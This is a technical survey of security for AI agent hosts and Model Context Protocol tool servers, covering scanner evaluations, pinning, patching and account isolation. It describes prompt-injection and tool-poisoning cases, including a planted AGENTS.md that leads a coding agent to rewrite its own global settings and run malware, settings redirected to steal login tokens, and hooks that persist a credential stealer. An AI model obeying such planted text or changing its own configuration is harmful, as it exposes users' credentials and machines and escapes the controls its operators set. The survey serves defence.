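# Endpoint hardening, sandboxing, attestation and independent traffic auditing for AI agent hosts

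## What an agent host is and what its compromise means

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that can act on what the model writes. The model only produces text. To edit a file or close a support ticket, it writes a request (a tool call), which a separate application reads and carries out. The agent host is this application together with the machine it runs on, often a developer's own laptop. Host applications include Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor and OpenAI's coding assistant Codex. The model usually runs in its provider's data centre and exchanges text with the host over the internet.

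Huang, Huang and colleagues observed in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) that security research on this arrangement has dealt mainly with tool servers, the programs that offer tools to an agent. The threat model in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), for instance, has an adversary who controls the descriptions of its own server's tools but not the host. This is a reasonable way to isolate what a malicious server can do, but it leaves out the case where an attacker has already reached the host, a plausible situation on a laptop full of other software.

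### One tool call from start to finish

Hosts commonly reach tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services. MCP standardizes the message format, so a tool written once can work with many hosts. *Architecture* (2026), part of the official MCP specification, divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host creates a separate client for each server it uses, and each client communicates only with its own server. A server can be a program on the same machine or a service on the internet.

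Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to find the ticket about a login bug and fix the bug. The host first assembles the text the model will read: the request, the conversation so far, any files it has already opened, and descriptions of the available tools, which the clients have fetched from their servers. At this point the host holds nearly everything of value. It runs under the developer's user account, can normally open whatever the developer can, and keeps credentials of its own. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) catalogues what four coding agents leave on disk, often accessible to any program the same user runs. The list includes login tokens for the model provider, settings that may contain API keys, trusted folders, tool server configuration and transcripts of past sessions.

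The host sends the assembled text to the model, which returns the name of a tool and some arguments, such as a ticket search for "login bug". The model has no access to the disk or the ticket system. It receives only the parts of the developer's files that the host put into the text, and its answer has no effect until the host acts on it. The host decides whether to run the tool, and may first check a list of permitted commands or ask the developer. MCP leaves this decision to the host, and its maintainers acknowledge, in a sentence the NSA quotes, that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

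If the host allows the call, the client writes it as a message in JSON-RPC, a plain-text format for calling a function in another program. The message contains the method `tools/call`, the tool's name and the arguments. Before July 2026, the client and server began with a handshake and could then keep a session open. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both, so each request is now self-contained, with its own protocol version and client capabilities. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses MCP, a call over the web also repeats the method and tool name in its headers, where equipment between the client and server can read them without parsing the message. The client holds the connection and any token the server requires.

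The ticket server runs the search. It holds a credential for the ticket system, which lets it read or close tickets. Under the protocol's design, the server gets only the information it needs, and the full conversation history stays with the host. The server returns the result through the client to the host, which adds it to the text and sends everything to the model again. The model outputs a request for the next action, and the cycle repeats.

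A coding agent may fix the bug without a tool server, because it can inspect the repository and run commands directly on the machine. For the file edits and the test run, the host then has the files, the credentials and the power to act together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks the host as the most trusted party, followed by the client, then servers, which deserve only conditional trust, and outside services, which deserve none. Consent prompts, limits on servers and the separation between servers are all code in the host application, so an attacker who can change the application can switch them off.

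### Local and remote tool servers

MCP has two standard ways of carrying messages. The one for local servers is stdio, short for standard input and output. The client launches the server as a subprocess, a child program on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text through the input and output streams that the operating system gives every program (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). The other is Streamable HTTP, in which the client sends each message as a web request to a single address (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

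A stdio server runs as an ordinary program under the user's account. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026), which covers research by the security firm Adversa AI, reports that such a program can read the user's login keys for other machines, cloud credentials and the source code of unrelated projects before the model has done any reasoning. In late 2025, Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar clients ran local servers without a sandbox by default, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). MCP's authorization rules do not cover the stdio transport either. According to a glossary from Zuplo, a vendor of API gateways, a stdio server takes its credentials from environment variables, which the machine passes to the program when it starts. The ticket system's key is therefore also on the laptop.

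A remote server cannot open the laptop's files. It receives what the host sends and can keep the ticket system's credential in its own data centre. Authorization in MCP is optional, according to the NSA, but a server may require the client to present a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. The laptop then has to store the token, and a thief who copies it can call the server from anywhere.

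The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, sorts these arrangements into three deployment patterns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026). In an all-local deployment, client and server share one machine. In a single-tenant hybrid, the client connects over HTTP to a hosted server that serves one customer. In a multi-tenant cloud, clients from many customers connect to a shared server, and the provider has to isolate those customers from one another.

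According to CoSAI, the security of the all-local pattern depends entirely on the host system. A server started over stdio typically has the same user privileges as the application that started it, with no network boundary or central control between them. The server is therefore exposed to the same threats as an ordinary laptop, such as malware, stolen credentials, tampered packages and physical access. CoSAI considers the pattern suitable for development and personal use, but wants the servers sandboxed even then. It also recommends stdio rather than HTTP for local servers, because a malicious web page can sometimes make the browser connect to an HTTP server on the same machine.

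In the hybrid pattern, the server moves to the cloud and relies on the cloud's controls, but the client still runs locally. CoSAI notes that this client has much the same security implications as before. Even if a company hosts all its tool servers in a well-guarded data centre, the calls to them still come from a laptop.

### What "compromised" can mean

People use the word for at least three conditions of an agent host, and they call for different responses.

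A misled agent follows an attacker's instructions while the software around it is intact. The usual cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. Help Net Security explained in *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) that this works because a model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved text as one stream of tokens, with no reliable way to mark which are commands and which are data. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, again ranks prompt injection as the most dangerous threat to applications built on language models, as Coker reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The hidden instructions can be in a web page, a source file, the ticket from the example above or a tool's description. Researchers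 call the last variant tool poisoning. Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients and found that five did not check tool descriptions for malicious content before passing them to the model.

An altered host is one whose agent application, client or configuration an attacker has changed or exploited. The model itself may still be working correctly. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes a package for using Codex that had been stealing developers' login tokens for a month. The malicious code was in the package people installed but not in the public source code. An attacker can also compromise a host through its configuration alone. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker can put a malicious startup command into a client's configuration, and the client will then run it with its own privileges.

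An attacker who compromises an agent host controls the user's account or the operating system. With the account, the attacker can read and change whatever the user can, including the agent's settings, tokens and local logs. An attacker who controls the operating system can also interfere with security software and other users' programs. The difference matters for any defence that runs on the same machine, because control of an account without administrator rights does not automatically give control of the operating system.

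### How one condition leads to the next

A case from October 2026 shows the progression on a single laptop. The security firm Forever Security found planted instructions on a customer's computer and reproduced the attack, as Help Net Security reported in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The instructions were in an AGENTS.md file, a plain text document that developers use to guide coding agents. The file was in the Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without the user's approval.

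A developer who has worked in that folder before might open Codex there and give it an unrelated task. Codex reads the file and follows it. The agent is now misled, but the application is still the one OpenAI shipped and the settings are still the developer's. Closing the session and deleting the file at this point would end the attack. But the planted instructions get the agent to change its own settings, which apply to the whole computer. The host is now altered, so every later Codex session runs the attacker's command, whichever project the developer opens, and deleting the original file no longer helps. Once that command starts a malicious program under the developer's account, the attacker can do anything on the machine that the account can, and has access to all the tokens and transcripts that Kramer catalogued.

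Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of Forever's attempts. Forever sells software that monitors agents, and most of its tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. Its product blocked the malicious package on the customer's computer. The researchers reproduced the full sequence themselves, but nobody has shown that an attacker completed it on that machine.

Forever also presents a version for Anthropic's Claude Code, which was much harder to fool and complied about half the time. That version changed a setting so that requests meant for Anthropic's model went to the researchers' server. Each request contained the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account without running any code on the laptop. In the next session, their server could also answer in place of the model and send the agent commands to run outside its sandbox, while the developer still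 saw the genuine application.

Attackers can skip stages. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's security researchers in which a coding agent followed the setup steps of a malicious repository and opened a connection that gave the attacker a command line with the developer's privileges. Misleading the agent was enough to take control of the machine, without changing the host's settings. Adversa AI's attack did not require misleading the agent. The attacker's program started when the developer opened a project folder and pressed Enter at a prompt whose default answer was yes. Conversely, someone who controls the user's account can rewrite the agent's settings or plant text for the model whenever they like.

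### Server-side scanning and the four defences

Server-side scanning means inspecting a tool server's code, configuration or tool descriptions for flaws or malicious content, usually before use. It protects the host and its user from the server and from whoever wrote or tampered with it. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes several kinds, including layered code analysis and AI agents that probe a server for weaknesses. Some scanners also read the client's configuration, but they still need an uncompromised machine to run on.

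The other defences deal with the host itself. *MCP-DPT* (2026) sorts protections for MCP by where they are placed. It also helps to ask whom each one protects, and from whom.

Endpoint hardening reduces what an attacker can exploit, change or steal on the machine that runs the agent. It protects the host from outsiders and from other software on the same computer.

A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, processes and network destinations that the agent and its tools can reach. It protects the user's machine and data from the agent, especially if the agent has been misled, but it does not protect the agent from whoever controls the underlying operating system.

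Attestation is signed evidence of what software or configuration a machine has loaded. Another party, such as a company server about to hand over a credential, checks this evidence to protect itself from a host that is not running what it should. Some attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operating system cannot read or change. A TEE can also protect the agent's software from the machine's administrator. CoSAI cautions that a TEE does not address vulnerabilities in the code running inside it.

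An independent audit is a record of the agent's actions, collected and stored where the host cannot change it, often at a gateway (a proxy between clients and tool servers). With this record, the organisation and any later investigators do not have to rely on the host's own logs, which an attacker may have edited. A gateway records only the calls that pass through it, so it misses any command the agent runs directly on the host.

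## What scanning tool servers finds and what it leaves to other defences

A scanner can stop a malicious tool server before any agent host runs it. If a marketplace rejects the server at submission, the marketplace's users never encounter it, however secure or insecure their own machines are. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *When MCP Servers Attack* that marketplaces should be the first line of defence, auditing servers before release and monitoring them afterwards. They found that existing marketplaces had yet to build robust auditing, so companies and individual developers often have to scan a server themselves before connecting to it.

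### How scanners examine a server

The simplest scanners look for known signs of an attack. Cisco's open-source MCP Scanner includes rules written in YARA, a language malware analysts use to describe suspicious patterns. The rules apply to the server's manifest, which lists each tool's name, description and input format. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one rule that looks for coercive phrases such as "tool will not work unless". Such rules run locally without a language model, but their writers must anticipate the attacker's wording.

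Static code analysis reads the server's program without running it. A common technique, taint analysis, marks data from outside as untrusted and follows it through the code to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. Suppose the ticket server from the earlier example pasted the search text into an operating-system command. Anyone who controlled the search text could add a second command, and the server would run that too. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes it a central rule for server developers never to pass client input directly to a system operation.

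*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) also traces data in the opposite direction, when a tool fetches outside text and returns it to the model. To start either trace, the analyser has to find the functions that outsiders can call. Existing analysers recognize these in web frameworks such as Flask, where the code declares each route explicitly. MCP servers register their tools in many ways, so the same analysers often miss the tool functions.

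Static analysis can also miss vulnerable servers because of the language they are written in. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static analyser flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it could not parse JavaScript properly. Running the servers in a sandbox and watching their behaviour exposed all seven. This is a serious gap because many popular MCP projects are distributed through npm, the JavaScript package ecosystem. Of the 91 that *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tried to run, 54 came from npm.

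Code analysis is of little use when the malicious part is ordinary prose. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that a server can compromise a machine without running any malicious code of its own. Its tool description can lead the model to request the host's built-in file and command tools, and the host then carries out the harmful actions.

Some scanners therefore use a language model to interpret the server's text. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) presents DCIChecker, which compares each tool's description with its code in both directions and uses a further prompt to settle disagreements. Mismatches were widespread in the 2,214 real servers studied, and included side effects that the descriptions left out. A mismatch does not prove malice, because careless documentation can also cause one, but it helps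 a reviewer decide what to inspect.

Scanners can also probe a running server by calling its tools. *Exposed by Design* (2026) argues that source code and marketplace entries cannot show how an operator configured a deployed server or whether the server enforces access control. It cites Zhou and colleagues' survey of 7,973 servers on the public internet, most of which lacked credentials for OAuth, a standard way of granting access on the web.

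A probe can also confirm a suspected flaw. MCP-FSD, the scanner in *My Credentials, Please* (2026), first screens the source code for file tools that may access files they shouldn't. It then runs the server with fake credentials on disk and sends it a malicious request and a harmless one for comparison. If the server returns the contents of a forbidden file, the scanner has confirmed a leak.

Developers often combine these methods. *MCPGuard* describes a layered design that filters obvious threats with pattern rules, passes the rest to a neural network trained on examples of MCP attacks, and sends the uncertain cases to a language model. This saves money because the language model, the slowest and most expensive check, runs least often.

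### How much scanners catch

Connor, a scanner that Huang, Zhao and colleagues built, first looks for malicious commands in the server's start-up configuration and works out what each tool is supposed to do. It then calls the tools from a simulated host and checks, step by step, whether their behaviour departs from that purpose. Connor achieved an F1 score of 94.6% on its developers' own test set. F1 combines the share of malicious servers that a scanner catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

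The researchers also ran Connor on 1,672 servers from public marketplaces and identified two malicious ones. This is useful because removing a malicious server from a marketplace protects everyone who would have installed it. The result also shows that a marketplace scanner needs a very low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless servers would produce about 17 false alarms in a collection of this size, compared with the two malicious servers Connor identified.

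Zhao and colleagues tested two popular scanners, MCP-Scan and AI-Infra-Guard, on servers they had built to be malicious. MCP-Scan, from the security firm Invariant Labs, analyses tool descriptions and the flow of data between tools. AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses a language model to inspect configuration files and source code. The researchers divided attacks into 12 categories, according to which part of the server carries the malicious content, and generated ten servers for each. The parts include tools, resources (data a server offers for reading) and prompts (reusable request templates). A detection counted only if the scanner identified the attack itself, not an unrelated weakness.

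MCP-Scan detected 4 of the 120 servers, or about 3%. AI-Infra-Guard detected 63 of the 110 servers in the eleven categories below, or 57%.

| Malicious part of the server | MCP-Scan | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Server name and other metadata | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Launch or connection settings | 0/10 | 8/10 |
| Start-up code | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Tool descriptions | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Tool code | 0/10 | 7/10 |
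| Tool output | 0/10 | 2/10 |
| Resource descriptions | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Resource code | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Resource output | 0/10 | 7/10 |
| Prompt descriptions | 0/10 | 5/10 |
| Prompt code | 0/10 | 10/10 |

In the twelfth category, in which a prompt's output distorts what the user asked for, MCP-Scan found nothing, and Zhao and colleagues describe AI-Infra-Guard's performance as weak. AI-Infra-Guard was good at finding malicious code and settings but much worse at finding misleading text. MCP-Scan found only poisoned tool descriptions, which is roughly what its developers designed it to find, so its low score mostly reflects the many kinds of attack it does not check for.

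In the 2025 test, AI-Infra-Guard used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since surpassed. A current model would probably do better on the misleading text. The test included no harmless servers, so it did not measure how often either scanner raises a false alarm.

A scan with AI-Infra-Guard also took about ten minutes, cost about $0.50 and gave unstable results. An attacker can produce new servers for far less. With ten interchangeable tools and ten resources, the researchers' generator can assemble 1,046,529 different servers, and scanning them all at $0.50 each would cost more than $500,000. A marketplace could avoid much of this cost by recognizing components it had already examined.

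### The scanner comparison in the ACE study

King and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner as part of Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), a larger study that recorded 4,047 agent sessions. In some sessions, the agent used a real third-party tool server that the researchers had modified to behave maliciously. They ran the scanner offline with all ten YARA rule sets but without its optional language-model analyser, so the result applies only to the pattern rules.

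The scanner flagged 116 (15.9%) of the 731 sessions in which the modified servers carried out a successful attack, and 16.3% of the 1,140 sessions in which no attack took effect. A warning was therefore almost no help in predicting whether an attack would succeed. Some of the 1,140 sessions involved a malicious server whose attack never fired, and the scanner was arguably right to flag those, so 16.3% is not quite a false-alarm rate for harmless servers.

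Paraphrasing defeated some of the rules. One malicious description told the agent that "every read MUST first read" a private login key, and presented this as a compliance requirement. A person would notice the demand at once, but the relevant rule missed it because it contained none of the phrases the rule matches. A language-model analyser might have caught it.

A larger problem was that 52 of the researchers' 82 malicious modifications left the manifest byte-for-byte identical to the original. They changed only what the server did, for example by reading a credential file during an otherwise legitimate call. To detect these attacks, even a perfect scanner would have to inspect the code or run the server.

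Of the 4,047 sessions, 2,068 (51%) had no tool server to scan, so better server scanning would not help in them. The malicious instructions came from a file, a web page, the agent's saved memory, a retrieved document or the user's own request, and the agent acted on them with its built-in tools. King and colleagues' best detectors, which used records of what the agent's processes did, caught far more than the scanner.

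Tampered servers accounted for 49% of the sessions, and the scanner caught 15.9% of the attacks that took effect through them. As a rough estimate, if tampered servers also accounted for 49% of the attacks, the scanner would catch about 8% of all attacks (0.49 × 0.159 = 0.078).

That assumption is roughly right for ACE. The study's counts for each attack type add up to 1,358 successful attacks, and the scanner caught 116 of them, or 8.5%. But the researchers chose how many attacks of each type to stage. A company whose developers install many unfamiliar servers could face a very different mix, so neither figure estimates what scanning would catch there.

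### Running an untrusted server in order to scan it

MCP-Scan has to launch a local server to read its tool descriptions, because the tool list comes from the running program. As Zhao and colleagues note, any malicious code in the start-up routine runs before the scan finishes. A local server normally runs with the user's own access, so if a developer scans a suspicious one on a work laptop, the server may already have stolen something by the time the warning appears.

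The remedy is to run the server where it can do little harm. SandScope, a tool from Tan and colleagues, can do this for programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable code format. It runs them through the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), which gives a program only the resources that the person running it provides. SandScope supplies a few selected environment variables and one prepared folder, and it denies or controls network access by default. Start-up code still runs, but it cannot reach the user's real files and keys.

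SandScope also uses the run to look for leaks. It plants unique marker values, called canaries, in the environment variables, the folder and the arguments of each tool call. It then calls the tools and searches for the canaries in any output that a host would pass to the model. If the canary from an environment variable appears in a tool's result, the tool can expose whatever secret a real user keeps there. The search also recognizes canaries in a few simple encodings, such as base64, but not ones that the server has encrypted, compressed or summarized.

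On 30 test programs, SandScope correctly identified 16 of the 18 with a problem and raised no false alarms on the other 12. Real servers were harder to scan, mainly because many would not run. Of the 91 projects that Tan and colleagues tried, 35 completed a basic scan, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start properly, and 6 failed or timed out during a tool call. Some servers do nothing without credentials or a particular setup, which an automated scanner may lack.

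The researchers then called more tools on those 35 servers. They got 33 running again and saw canaries reach the model-visible output in 12 of them. Some of these cases were harmless, such as an error message that repeated the search term. Four servers showed signs of network activity that the researchers did not expect from the servers' descriptions. Tan and colleagues caution that a scan without findings does not prove that a server is safe, since a leak may occur only with an argument or in a situation that the scan did not cover.

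WASI did not contain most of these real servers. They were ordinary programs, so SandScope mainly ran them natively, which adds no containment. Tan and colleagues recommend putting such servers in an operating-system sandbox, for example with Docker or Bubblewrap. Scans should run on a machine or in a container without real credentials, because even a short run gives the server time to copy them.

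### Servers that change after approval

A scan describes a server only as it was on the day of the scan. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a calculator server that passes its review. Six months later, an attacker takes over the maintainer's account and adds instructions to the tool's description that tell the agent to steal cloud credentials. The developer who approved the tool never sees the change. Security researchers call this a rug pull, particularly when the maintainer planned it from the start.

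Common host behaviour makes rug pulls easy. Zhao and colleagues found that most hosts start every configured server each time they open, without asking the user again. The server author's configuration may also make the host download the latest version at every launch. The user can then end up running a different program from the one they approved, without having changed anything.

A user who approves a server also typically approves every tool it offers, including any it adds later, because the host learns about the tools from the server itself, as *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out. An encrypted web connection confirms that the host has reached the address it asked for, but not that the user should trust the server there. *MCP-38* describes an attacker who buys a trusted server's expired domain name and runs a malicious server at that address. Every client still configured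 with the address then connects to the malicious server.

Pinning is the usual defence against silent changes. When the user approves a tool, the client computes and stores a hash of its definition, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. Whenever the server sends its tool list, the client computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. If the two differ, the client should warn the user and ask for approval again. *MCP-38* recommends this, and MCP-Scan supports a form of it. Pinning would catch the altered calculator description however the attacker had worded it, because the client doesn't have to judge what the text means.

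Checking the hash of a tool's definition would not catch an attacker who leaves the definition alone, so it would miss all 52 ACE modifications that changed only the server's behaviour. For a local server, the user can also pin the package to a specific version and check a hash of its code. *MCP-38* recommends that authors sign both their code and their tool definitions, with a permanent public log of every version. These measures are weaker for remote servers, because the client cannot inspect the running code and can only watch for changes in how the server responds.

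Pinning a version protects against malicious updates, but it also delays security fixes. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* lists several MCP packages that users should update to remove known flaws, including a widely used server for Git. A team that pins its servers therefore needs a routine for scanning and approving new versions. The stored hashes also need protection, because an attacker who controls the user's account can usually replace them along with the rest of the client's settings.

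### Why a clean scan says little about the host

Scanner research generally assumes that the host is sound. Huang, Zhao and colleagues assume "uncompromised host applications and LLMs" and an attacker who cannot interfere with network traffic. Zhao and colleagues assume that the host and client are correctly implemented and not malicious. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* allows for "honest-but-flawed" hosts, which may fail to check a server properly but do not work for the attacker.

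These assumptions limit what a clean result means, because the same server can be dangerous on one host and nearly harmless on another. Zhao and colleagues found that a poisoned tool description succeeded every time against GPT-4o in a simple test host. When they gave that host Cursor's standing instructions, the success rate fell to 6.7%. An attacker who can change those instructions can presumably raise the rate again, and a scan of the server would return the same result.

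An altered host can also misuse a good server. An attacker who has changed the client can make it send the ticket server a valid request to close every ticket, using the developer's token. A scanner would find nothing wrong with the server's code or descriptions. If the scanner runs on the same controlled machine, the attacker may also be able to change its report. Scanning on a separate, clean machine protects the report, but the compromised host can still ignore it.

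The literature on scanners discusses other defences, but mostly as further protection against bad servers. *MCPXKIT* (2025) identifies two main lines of MCP defence research, scanning servers and monitoring interactions between clients and servers, and *MCPGuard* organizes its survey the same way. Zhao and colleagues add that hosts should refuse dangerous launch settings and that users should run local servers from an account with minimal rights, suggestions that overlap with hardening and sandboxing. However, no scanner paper appears to present hardening, sandboxing, attestation and independent audit together as the complement to scanning when the host itself is compromised.

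*MCP-DPT* shows more broadly where current defences are concentrated. It lists 49 attacks, assigns each to the layer of an MCP system that should stop it first, and compares them with 13 existing defences. It counts an attack as covered if a defence is in a position to detect, block or limit it, but does not measure how often the defence succeeds. The mapping is therefore better evidence of gaps than of protection. For example, Cisco's scanner counts as covering tool poisoning, although its pattern rules missed most of the attacks in ACE.

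Tool poisoning is the best-defended attack in the mapping, with 11 of the 13 defences covering it. The mapping shows persistent gaps in the host's control over what the agent does, the network connection, and the supply chain through which servers reach users. None of the 13 defences covers control-flow hijacking at the host, in which malicious content diverts the agent into actions the user did not ask for. Only one covers an attacker who intercepts traffic between client and server. The mapping is also incomplete for compromised hosts, because it deals mainly with attackers who control tools, servers or the supply chain.

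The software inside the host also has flaws. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) examines the software development kits (SDKs) used to build MCP clients and servers, and notes that the security tools it reviews all analyse or protect the server instead. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, the client-side cases often involve the moment a server becomes trusted. A client may add a server when the user clicks a special link, imports a settings file or lets the application search for servers in the background. If the client does not ask for clear confirmation, an attacker can add a server that nobody has scanned. The paper recommends that clients require explicit approval for each such change.

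## Hardening the machine and the agent application

Hardening starts with an inventory of agent clients, because a client that asks before trusting a new server is little help if nobody knows it is installed. Administrators then install available fixes, give the agent its own account, lock its settings, remove long-lived secrets from the disk and restrict which software can run. Endpoint detection, which watches the machine for signs of an intruder, comes last because it deals with attacks that got past the earlier steps.

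### Finding the agents, clients and tool servers

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments. The survey found that 50.8% of the developers had at least one MCP server and 43% ran two or more AI coding tools. Some of the servers were missing from the company's central inventory.

Canale and Soulis also built a detector for Windows. On their test machine, Claude Code left six kinds of evidence: its program name, running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration files and traces of past use. A home-made agent written as a short Python script left only a connection to the model provider and a running shell (the program that carries out typed commands). An inventory of installed software would have listed this agent as Python.

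Configuration files are a good place to look for tool servers because clients list them there even when nothing is running. Codex keeps its list in `~/.codex/config.toml` and Cursor in `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, where `~` stands for the user's home folder. A project can also have its own list, such as an `.mcp.json` file in the repository. Canale and Soulis's detector did not read those project files, and it could not detect agents inside containers, virtual machines or WSL, which runs Linux within Windows. A fuller inventory would search all of these places and record each server's version and start command.

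### Patching clients and software kits

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* searched the CVE database, the public catalogue of software flaws, and confirmed 24 MCP vulnerabilities disclosed up to February 2026. Eleven were in servers, eight in clients and five in SDKs, so a company that patched only its servers would leave more than half of the vulnerabilities open. Twenty-one were rated Critical or High. The sample is small, and researchers may be more likely to report serious flaws, so the typical MCP flaw could well be milder.

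One of the client flaws, CVE-2026-23523, was in Dive, a desktop host. A specially made link could add an attacker's server to Dive's configuration, or replace an existing one, without proper confirmation from the user. Version 0.13.0 fixed this by requiring stronger confirmation.

CVE-2025-66414 was a vulnerability in the official MCP SDK for TypeScript. The SDK's HTTP transport did not protect against DNS rebinding, an attack that begins when the user opens a malicious web page. The page's domain name first resolves to the attacker's server, then the attacker changes it to resolve to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. The browser still treats that address as part of the attacker's site, so the page can send requests to a tool server on the user's laptop. Version 1.24.0 turned on protection, but users of an application built with the SDK had to wait for its developer to adopt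 the new version.

*Compatibility at a Cost* found many more possible problems by running an automated analysis on ten official SDKs. The analysis looked for parts of the MCP specification that each SDK leaves out, then judged whether an attacker could exploit each omission. It reported 1,265 potential risks. These are better treated as leads to investigate, because about 14% of the reported omissions were false alarms and the exploitability check ruled out only 5 of 1,270. Maintainers acknowledged 20 of a sample of 26 reports sent to them, and gave 5 high priority.

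Many of the omissions don't violate the specification, because most of its requirements are optional or conditional. For example, it recommends that a server notify its clients when its list of tools changes. The TypeScript SDK sends this notice but the Python SDK did not, so a host that relied on the notice could miss a poisoned description. A host that fetches the tool list and compares hashes itself does not need it.

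Some agent applications need patching far more often than once a month. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 security advisories for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, between January 31 and April 15, 2026. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 by May 15. The count is high partly because many researchers were examining OpenClaw, but attackers can also use each advisory to find weaknesses in machines that have not yet been updated.

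### Trust that arrives through a link or a shared project

The flaw in Dive was one case of a wider problem with one-click installation. The Model Context Protocol proposal *mcp client security requirements for local server* warned that clients with this feature could run a command hidden in the installation link without showing it to the user. The protocol's security guidance now requires such clients to show the exact command, including all its arguments, and wait for explicit approval. The protocol also requires the dialog to make clear that the command runs code on the user's computer.

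Displaying a tool call's parameters helps only if users can see them. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) found that the approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding assistant, displayed every parameter, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. In the paper's demonstration, stolen credentials were out of view, so a hurried user could approve the call without seeing them.

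A developer can also import an attacker's settings by opening someone else's project. Teams share a working setup by committing Claude Code's project settings to a repository, and Anthropic says every teammate who copies the repository gets them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-21852, through which a project's settings could redirect Claude Code's traffic and login tokens to an attacker, as Forever Security's attack did.

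Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, looked for riskier choices in public GitHub repositories. Of the 2,660 repositories with an assembled agent setup, 409 (15.4%) had at least one of three problems:

| Declaration in the repository | Setups |
|---|---|
| A tool server package with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) |
| A skill that approves a broad set of tools in advance | 101 (3.8%) |
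| Settings that give broad permission to run commands | 67 (2.5%) |

Among the setups that configured any MCP server, 24.5% did not pin the version of at least one server. These repositories are not necessarily malicious, but anyone who adopts such a setup may run a different server version from the one its author tested, or let the agent run any Python program without asking.

### A separate account for the agent

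Running the agent under a low-privilege account limits what it can reach if one of these attacks succeeds. An administrator creates an account without administrator rights, gives it access to the project folder and denies it the developer's home folder. The agent and its local tool servers run under that account. A misled agent can still damage the project, but it cannot read the developer's login keys or edit `~/.zshrc`, a file of commands the developer's shell runs at startup.

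NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends sandboxing the whole code editor and everything it starts, and running them as a separate user where possible. Sandboxing only the agent's own commands leaves tool servers and other programs that the editor launches outside the sandbox.

The two accounts still share the project. If a misled agent hides a command in a test script and the developer later runs the tests, the command runs with the developer's full access. Developers need to review the agent's changes before running the code, or run it in the agent's account.

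### Why agent configuration is executable

Much of an agent's configuration can run code, though it looks like ordinary settings. A hook is a shell command that the agent application runs automatically, for example at the start of a session or just before a tool call. The entry for a local tool server includes the command that the client runs to start it. Skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks, can include scripts that run when the agent uses the skill.

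The agent also reads instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md as standing guidance. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that the agent cannot tell which lines the user wrote and which an attacker's skill inserted. One added sentence can therefore steer every later session, even after the user removes the skill.

Attackers have used this in practice. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a supply-chain attack called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 npm packages in May 2026. The malware added a hook to `.claude/settings.json` that ran whenever a Claude Code session started. It also added a task to the settings of the code editor VS Code that ran when the developer opened the folder. Both restarted a program that collected credentials and then looked for other repositories to infect in the same way.

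As in the attack on Codex, deleting the original source, here the npm package, would not help while the changed settings remained. Clearing the conversation or switching models would not help either, because the attack did not depend on the model. Cleaning such a machine requires inspecting the agent's settings, hooks, skills and editor tasks, and rebuilding them from a trusted copy.

### NVIDIA's rule for configuration files

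NVIDIA's AI Red Team says an agent must never be able to write to its own configuration files, even with the user's approval. Only a person editing the files directly should be able to change them. The rule covers hooks, tool server settings, skills and instruction files, including those inside the project where the agent otherwise works freely.

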